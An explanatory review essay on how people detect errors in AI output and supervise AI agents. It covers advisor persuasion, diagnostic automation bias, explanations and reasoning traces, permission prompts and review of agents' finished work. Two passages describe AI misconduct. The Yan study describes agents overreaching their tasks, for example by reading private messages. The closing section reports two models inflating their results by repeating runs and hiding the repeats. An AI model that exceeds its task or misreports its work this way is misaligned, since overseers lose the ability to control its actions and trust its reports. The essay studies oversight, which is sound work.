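This is less irrational than it looks. Every advisor agreed with the participant on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two, so without feedback, participants could tell the advisor that was always right from the one that was always wrong only by judging their arguments. They did notice a difference on the early questions of the second experiment, where they felt sure of their answers. The advisor that was always wrong won 53% of its disagreements on those questions, while the one that was always right won 83%. But participants didn't carry their suspicion over to the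 last question. A workplace equivalent would be a reviewer who senses that one paragraph is wrong, overrules it, never learns whether she was right, and trusts the next paragraph as much as before.

People can also distrust an advisor and still be persuaded by it. In the second experiment, participants rated the advisor that was always wrong as making more errors than the one that was always right (4.0 versus 3.0 out of 7), but it persuaded them just as often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been somewhat aware of the problem, but not enough to change their behaviour.

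The fourth experiment compared AI advisors with human ones, this time with feedback and participants recruited online. When the advisor disagreed on the very first question, the AI persuaded 83% of people and the humans 50%. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of advisor they had. Nearly everyone with an AI advisor guessed correctly, but 53% of those with a human advisor thought it was an AI. Believing that a human advisor was a machine made almost no difference to how often people gave way (51% against 47%). The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematical arguments in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. The content of the messages seems to have mattered more than whether people thought the advisor was an AI, although participants gave their guesses only at the end.

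The researchers had told these advisors to persuade, whereas a model that makes a mistake ordinarily just states it. The one-line hints are closer to that ordinary case, and they persuaded far fewer people. People with good reason to be confident are fairly unlikely to accept a wrong answer that a model only states, but much more likely to accept one it argues for.

### Doctors who had the case in front of them

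Students and online workers may defer to a model because they know little and have little to lose, but professionals have training and, usually, their own evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside the usual medical references.

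For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes them as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

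Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. The second group's averages include the three cases where its advice was sound. If that group did as well on those cases as the first group did, it got only about 62% of the flawed cases right, and the wrong advice lowered its accuracy on them by nearly 30 percentage points.

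Even on the flawed cases, most leading diagnoses were correct, a far better result than people achieved on puzzles or films. But the trial had no group without AI, and doctors working alone might also have got fewer than 90% right. Some of the 30 points may therefore reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

The objection partly applies here too, because ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations were good and the doctors had no particular reason to expect sabotage. But unlike the people answering film questions, the doctors had the full case and medical references to check the recommendations against, and they had been trained to do so. The trial is evidence that such training is not enough, but it can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor took the course.

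*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues which suggests that experience partly protects radiologists against accepting an AI's wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they thought came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

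| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some deference was reasonable after ten correct suggestions in a row. But each radiologist could also see the image, and the very experienced ones evidently used it more. This comparison also lacks an unaided group, so it doesn't show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without any suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Their accuracy fell significantly below it when the AI's advice was wrong. The review adds that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check independently.

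### Copying numbers from a table

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes the experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite. Participants extracted greenhouse gas emissions from ten tables in company reports, with AI suggestions, and the researchers scored their answers against values that experts had established beforehand. Checking required no expertise because the correct figure was in the table, much as the notice period was in clause 31.

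The design also strengthens the finding that people with a favourable attitude to AI corrected fewer wrong suggestions. Participants recruited from an earlier survey had answered questions about AI a week before they were invited to what looked like an unrelated task, so how the task went can't have affected their attitudes. It could have affected the trust ratings in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Some other trait, such as a general readiness to take things on trust, could still explain both the attitude and the missed corrections.

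Annotators who could see the table had better evidence than the AI's answer, so the remaining defence for accepting its errors is that checking takes effort. People corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra effort. An annotator who will never use the emissions figures may reasonably decide that another check isn't worth the trouble, but that decision doesn't help anyone who has to rely on the figures.

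## Do explanations and visible reasoning help people find errors?

An explanation helps people find errors if it makes an answer easier to check. Many explanations don't, and mainly make people more likely to accept the answer, right or wrong. Reasoning traces may be somewhat more useful, but there is little evidence on them.

Suppose the lease summary gave a reason for the notice period. If the model wrote "three months (clause 31)", the property manager could open the clause and find the mistake within a minute. If it instead wrote that three months is usual for a lease of this length and gives both sides time to plan, she would have nothing to look up, but she might still be reassured, because a person who can explain an answer usually understands it.

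### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more often would raise their accuracy. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

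Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

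People with the AI's help did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. Explanations did not detectably improve accuracy further. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so a few obvious mistakes by the AI may have taught them to be careful.

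Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that such disappointing results arise because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem, many people will do neither and accept the answer. They therefore expect an explanation to reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier.

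In five studies, a total of 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the screen also highlighted the AI's path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest ones (50 by 50 squares), where checking whether the path crossed a wall was far less work than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, presumably because they were so tedious to trace through the maze. In another version, the path changed colour after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw it. Raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance.

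These results support the explanation that people check less carefully because checking takes effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to limit the influence of trust by giving the system no human features and not telling people how accurate it was.

The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, though, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A language model can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer whose only mistake is a false factual claim, which the reader may be unable to check from the text. The clause number in the lease example is more like the highlighted path. With it, the manager can read one paragraph instead of searching forty pages, and the mistake in that paragraph is obvious.

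### Explanations compared with sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictitious model answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to sources, or with both. The table gives their results, along with the sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) calculated from the pooled rates.

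| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so people often found the model's wrong answers more plausible than its right ones.

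Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept an answer, even a wrong one. They raised c by about 0.25 with or without sources, and had little consistent effect on d′. Sources helped people notice errors, raising d′ by 0.48 without an explanation and 0.27 with one, but hardly changed c.

People also rated how well each response justified its answer. Without sources, explanations of wrong answers scored 5.51 out of 7, and those of right answers scored 5.52. The researchers had told ChatGPT which answer to defend, and it evidently defended wrong answers as well as right ones.

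An explanation also made people less curious. When the model gave only a wrong answer, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it added an explanation. This measures whether people stop looking more directly than a truth rating does, though writing a question in an experiment is not the same as checking a document.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the answer was wrong and had no explanation, 28% clicked, and sources lowered acceptance of these answers by ten percentage points. If clicking alone caused the drop, acceptance must have fallen by about 36 points among those who clicked. That is plausible, because the linked pages were generally accurate and relevant even when the model's answer was wrong. People were right 60% of the time when they clicked and 49% when they had sources but didn't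 click, although this difference may arise because more careful people click more.

Yazan and colleagues found no such benefit from visiting web pages, probably because a quick search on the study's questions turned up pages supporting the wrong answer. A link makes checking easier, but it can't help people find a mistake that the linked page repeats. Links may also do harm, because people were more confident in their final answers when links were present.

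Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One put Brazil's share of the continent's population at more than two-thirds, but gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. This comparison involves only a few questions, which may have differed in other ways.

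### What happens when people see the reasoning

The explanations in those experiments supported an answer that somebody had already chosen. A model produces a reasoning trace before answering, however, so the trace might reveal hesitation or a mistake. Palod and colleagues compared traces with several alternatives. Their participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the exam problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

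The experiment had five groups of about 25 people. One saw only the answer. The others also saw the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The last two columns are again calculated from the pooled rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | d′ | c |
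|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer, but they accepted many more right ones. The trace seems to have made them readier to accept answers in general (a higher c) and also better at telling right from wrong (a higher d′). Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures for traces don't support this.

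People who saw no explanation also had the highest share of wrong answers among those they accepted, which Palod and colleagues call "false trust". The researchers suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That is probably true, but it implies that the explanations gave the other groups some useful information.

But people rejected 46% of the wrong answers with or without the trace, so it didn't help them catch more errors. It did help them reject fewer right answers. People who saw the trace were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and would have caught about 54% of the wrong ones if they had been no more ready to accept answers than people who saw only the answer. The group that saw arguments for and against was about as discerning as the trace group but less ready to accept answers, and it caught 53%.

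All of these differences are uncertain. The paper's significance tests compare each group with the one that saw both sides, so none compares traces with bare answers. The gap in d′ between the trace and bare-answer groups is 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.26 if the judgements are treated as independent. The true gap could be slightly below zero or as large as 0.9. The gap in c could also easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether traces help.

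The evidence for two-sided arguments is also weak. Of 12 tests on people's judgements, two were statistically significant. People who saw both sides were more accurate than those who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw a one-sided argument (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running 12 tests, and the paper's simpler intervals for both comparisons include zero. A study would need roughly 90 people per group to detect a seven-point difference in accuracy four times out of five.

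Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words in a review that counted for and against the AI's recommendation. When the AI was unsure, people who saw both kinds highlighted agreed with it less often than people who saw only the supporting words, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. Highlighting the opposing words seems to have changed how readily people agreed with the AI more than it improved their judgement.

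The content of the opposing argument also matters. Palod and colleagues give an example in which the model had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but showed none in the solution. A reader who noticed this might rightly become more confident in the answer, while one who noticed only that there were objections would become more doubtful of everything.

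The summaries deserve more attention because, according to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead of full traces. In this experiment, the summary seemed to help people less than the full trace, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A summary is quicker to read, but it may omit the step where the model went wrong.

### Missing steps are harder to spot than false ones

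People also catch some kinds of error much more often than others, which an average catch rate doesn't show. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in a model's reasoning about moral situations, each described in words and a picture. They showed 800 people one example each and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning shown | Share who reported an error |
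|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.75 for missing steps and about 1.5 for contradictions. The difference makes sense, because a reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences but can notice a missing premise only by knowing what should be there. If the summary leaves out a penalty clause in the lease, the model's reasoning may leave it out too, and then reading that reasoning carefully won't reveal the clause. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common error in the ordinary output of six models.

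Park and colleagues asked people directly whether there was an error, so people would probably catch fewer errors at work. Confident wording lowered the detection rate further, but it had no clear effect on how much people agreed with the model or said they trusted it.

The layout of the reasoning may also matter, and people don't necessarily prefer the layout that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people compare reasoning in six formats, some of it with planted errors. Participants preferred reasoning that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in a plain sequence of steps. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning, and to high trust combined with little willingness to verify. Fifty people is a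 small sample for six formats, but the result suggests that asking users which format they find clearest may be a poor way to choose one.

### A trace is not a record of how the model reached its answer

Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Traces are often unfaithful. Training a model to get answers right rewards text that leads to right answers, but doesn't ensure that the text mentions everything that influenced them. The model might answer "three months" because that period is common in the leases it was trained on, and still produce a trace about the wording of this lease. Lim and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found unfaithful reasoning. Palod and colleagues also cite such experiments, along with work in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer.

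A trace can also add support for an early guess instead of testing it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examined traces from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. When the model reasoned for longer, its wrong answers tended to appear earlier in the trace and recur more often, frequently with invented supporting details. In one example, the model began by expressing uncertainty and grew more confident without reaching the right answer. A reviewer might mistake such a trace for a long investigation that kept pointing to the same conclusion. The repetition could also make the conclusion seem truer, as it does in experiments on the illusory truth effect.

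An unfaithful trace can still help a reviewer check an answer, because she can test the trace's claims against something outside it. If it contains a calculation, she can redo it, and a valid derivation supports its conclusion no matter how the model arrived at it. If it cites clause 31, she can read that clause.

Faithfulness matters when she relies on the trace for information about the model's own work. A sentence such as "I have checked the schedules for amendments" gives her no evidence about the schedules unless she has reason to believe it. To check it, she would have to open the schedules herself or, if the model was working as an agent, look at a log of the files it opened. If the trace doesn't mention an improper consideration, she still can't conclude that the model ignored it.

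People seem to be poor at judging which texts describe a model's reasoning. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants reported in 56.5% of cases that the real trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They reported the same of the one-sided argument in 83% of cases, although a different model had written it after being given the answer.

When people found the real trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A feeling of understanding may make people less careful. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so those who had accepted an answer may have been more inclined to call its reasoning helpful.

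## How well do people supervise AI agents?

In the largest test so far, people who approved an agent's actions one at a time let through most of the dangerous ones. In smaller studies, people who inspected an agent's finished work missed about half of its errors. Much of the failure occurs before people have had time to tire, though repeated approvals also seem to make them less careful.

### What there is to check when a model acts

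Suppose the property manager hands the whole job to an agent. The agent opens the lease, writes the summary, enters the key dates in the client's calendar, emails the client and deletes the old drafts. She now has to judge the agent's actions as well as its text, and some of those actions, such as emailing the client, take effect before she has read the summary.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight. Developers limited in advance what an agent could do, worked out a plan with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. Many agents also pause for permission before certain actions.

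Each of these gives the manager different evidence. A request to delete 14 files from a folder called "drafts" contains no information about the notice period, and she can judge it only if she knows what is in the folder. A plan to read the lease, summarise it and record the dates would look fine, because the mistake comes later. She might be able to tell from a log of the agent's steps that it never opened the schedule of amendments, but she would have to notice that one line was missing among hundreds. The calendar entry contains the mistake, but nothing there marks it as one.

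The developers prioritized efficient oversight over perfect oversight. For instance, some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The developers' habits may not be typical, because they were heavy users of agents and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

### Approving one action at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

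Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The sample is large enough to estimate the overall catch rate to within about two percentage points, so the main doubt is whether that rate applies outside the experiment. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so a tester who noticed the command might reasonably have assumed it could do no harm there. However, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual and raised the catch rate. Anthropic doesn't report how much the testers knew about such commands, and people who don't program may not recognize a command that is clearly dangerous to a programmer.

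Anthropic also had a stake in the result. It published the figures to explain why an automated check would replace most prompts by default. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's stake is no reason to think the figures are false, but the company chose the commands and the setting, and both affect how badly people do.

The article doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so their sensitivity (d′) cannot be calculated. If they rejected 3% of those commands, the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code's users reject in real use, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion (c) about 1.5. If they rejected harmless commands as often as dangerous ones, their d′ would be zero.

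Anthropic takes the 3% as a sign that many users approve without looking. A high approval rate alone doesn't establish that, but users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

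Harmful actions also get past approval in real projects. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Deleting rows from a live database would count. The rate in ordinary sessions is presumably much lower, since all the graded sessions had been flagged.

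### Tired or trusting?

Approval fatigue is the usual explanation for such results, and it fits the fall from 17% to 5% well. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation.

But the testers already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, compared with 95% after 50 prompts. Fatigue during the session could therefore explain at most 12 of those 95 percentage points. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking "approve", which a new session wouldn't reset. The rest of the early failures must have had another cause, such as low stakes, unfamiliarity with the commands or confidence in the agent.

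The fall also has more than one possible cause, because 50 harmless requests may have both tired the testers and raised their opinion of the agent. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing was random. A rest break before the planted command would have helped separate the effects of tiredness and trust.

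An independent experiment found many unwarranted approvals in sessions too short to cause much fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

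One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They approved 40% of the overreaching actions and 94% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7, so this group was fairly good at telling the two kinds of action apart.

The 40% also includes approvals that were arguably not mistakes. People most often approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would welcome it. Excluding this call, the group approved 32% of the overreaching actions, including 35% of requests to read private messages and 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling.

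Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, but the tasks differed too much to tell why. Yan's participants read a plain-language description of each action, whereas Anthropic's testers saw commands. Overreach was also common in Yan's experiment, at seven actions in 18, and people tend to miss more when what they are looking for is rare.

Showing people fewer prompts did not make them stricter. In a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant. In a third group, participants wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For each type of action, they chose whether the agent should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

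| How the agent got permission | Average number of prompts | Share of overreaching actions approved when people saw a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A person decided on every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model passed some actions to the person | 10.0 | 46% |
| The person's own rules decided which to ask about | 10.9 | 67% |

The first group was the least lenient, but it should have been the most lenient if fatigue were the main problem. People in the third group chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then usually said yes. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is imperfect because the designs differed in several ways and Yan recruited some of the third group separately. It is also weak evidence about how people would supervise an agent that asks 200 times a day. Participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control,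 so a survey would not have shown which group let the most through.

### What practitioners say they do

People who use agents at work describe both causes. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% of those 107 said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default.

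A third of survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee found reading each request exhausting. Another was concerned at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests, which sounds more like a conclusion that the requests were safe than like fatigue. Both people would give the same survey answer, but rest would help only the first.

Other answers separate the causes better. About 32% said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably several times, and 57% said they are more likely to grant permission if they trust the tool or its maker, which supports the belief explanation. But 42% said they sometimes stop reading an agent's reasoning early because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they would run the code without reading it and ship it if it worked.

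In these accounts, people can trust an agent and still doubt what it reports. About 63% of the full sample said they sometimes doubted whether agents had taken the actions they claimed. One interviewee trusted the tool but said this didn't mean "it does what it claims to".

Practitioners also said they check riskier requests more carefully. About 77% said they do this for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% for unexpected requests. If they do, they could be supervising the requests that matter quite well even though they reject few requests overall. Anthropic's experiment suggests otherwise, since its planted command was both dangerous and unexpected, but it involved different people with less to lose. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and 70% of them believed they paid close attention to permissions.

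Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to assume that repeated approvals reflect a user's preferences. Some permission systems learn from a user's past choices, so if a person clicks "allow" because she is in a hurry, the software may stop prompting her for approval.

### Plans and interruptions

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely.

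Users may well review plans more carefully, because a plan arrives once, before much work has been done, and concerns what they want, which they know best. But the two rejection rates don't measure the same thing. A user may reject a sound plan because she has thought of something to add, so rejecting a plan can be an ordinary part of giving instructions.

The same kind of user who approves nearly every command is willing to send a plan back, which suggests that people who use agents haven't simply stopped paying attention. It is less clear whether this is because plans are rarer than commands, easier to understand or more often wrong.

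Experienced users also seem to shift from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic usage data showing that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption figures don't include problems that users failed to notice.

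### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Reviewing only the finished work avoids the stream of prompts, but errors are again hard to find in something that looks complete. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) began *Looks Fine to Me* by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. Some had chosen to check less, while others realised they were checking less only when something went wrong. One recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it".

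The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote a function, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a *silent defect*, which the checks didn't detect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

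Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it.

Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. A participant had to enter a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero, or spot the mistake by reading the code.

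The 43 failures break down as follows.

| Where the checking failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the compulsory one | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| A specific check for a different problem | 5 |
| A check that exposed the defect, which the participant didn't recognise | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Approval fatigue is a poor explanation for these failures. Participants had only six tasks, and after seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed more silent defects in the second half of the session (51%) than in the first (28%). They were about equally likely to do extra checking in both halves, but better at recognising defects in the second.

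Belief in the agent's competence could explain some of the evidence. One interviewee from the first study described becoming "mindless" once the agent was doing a good job. But the controlled study measured people's confidence in the final code, not their opinion of the agent. One participant said the passed checks had convinced them that the solution was correct, despite the warning in the instructions. This participant trusted the checks, and someone might trust them just as much if a colleague had written the code.

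Participants who knew more about programming also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether an obvious failure makes people more careful afterwards. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with failing checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people alert for a short time and that one success is enough to undo this effect.

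Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure. If the extra alertness had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly that level, but it fell to 9%. Chance probably explains at least part of the drop, since the 11 cases came from only six people.

The study also suggests that asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked may be more informative than asking how confident they are. Confidence ratings barely distinguished fixed defects from missed ones, while thoroughness ratings did somewhat better. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a point higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. However, the tasks were short, and the share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall figure of 39% applies only to this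 set of defects.

### A better display of the agent's steps

To check an agent's web search or booking, a reviewer may need to see the steps the agent took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent's display lists every step, with summaries and screenshots.

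In the first study, participants found the list long and repetitive, and they missed errors that affected the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. In another task, one participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, when the cart contained only two.

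The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a text that linked claims to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary covered different tasks, so the differences in these rates may have little to do with the summaries' design.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable, and one added that they could have followed a similar one. This is close to attributing understanding to the agent, because the reviewer sees the steps a competent person would take and infers that the agent carried them out competently. That inference is risky because an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong price. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments suggest that people expect an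 AI's abilities to resemble a person's more than they do.

The new display in the third study combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged four results with the original display and four with the new one, and half of the results were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
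|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct result (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught the same share of errors with the new display. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people no longer rejected two correct results, which could easily be due to chance. The time saving could also be due to chance, because there were so few participants.

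The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a correct one, so a firm could have used their doubt to decide when to get a second opinion. With the new display, that difference disappeared.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed. The display showed a tick whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if the agent was wrong. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. One participant pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

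Approval fatigue doesn't seem to explain these findings either, since each person judged only eight results and spent nearly four minutes on each. Real users would probably spend less time, and several participants said they wouldn't put in so much effort in everyday life.

### When the agent writes the report

A busy reviewer may read only the agent's account of its work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how misleading such an account can be. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for training AI models. Epoch compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

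Fable 5 and Sol both fell far short, and both write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so repeating a run often enough and reporting the best score can make a useless method look effective. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out.

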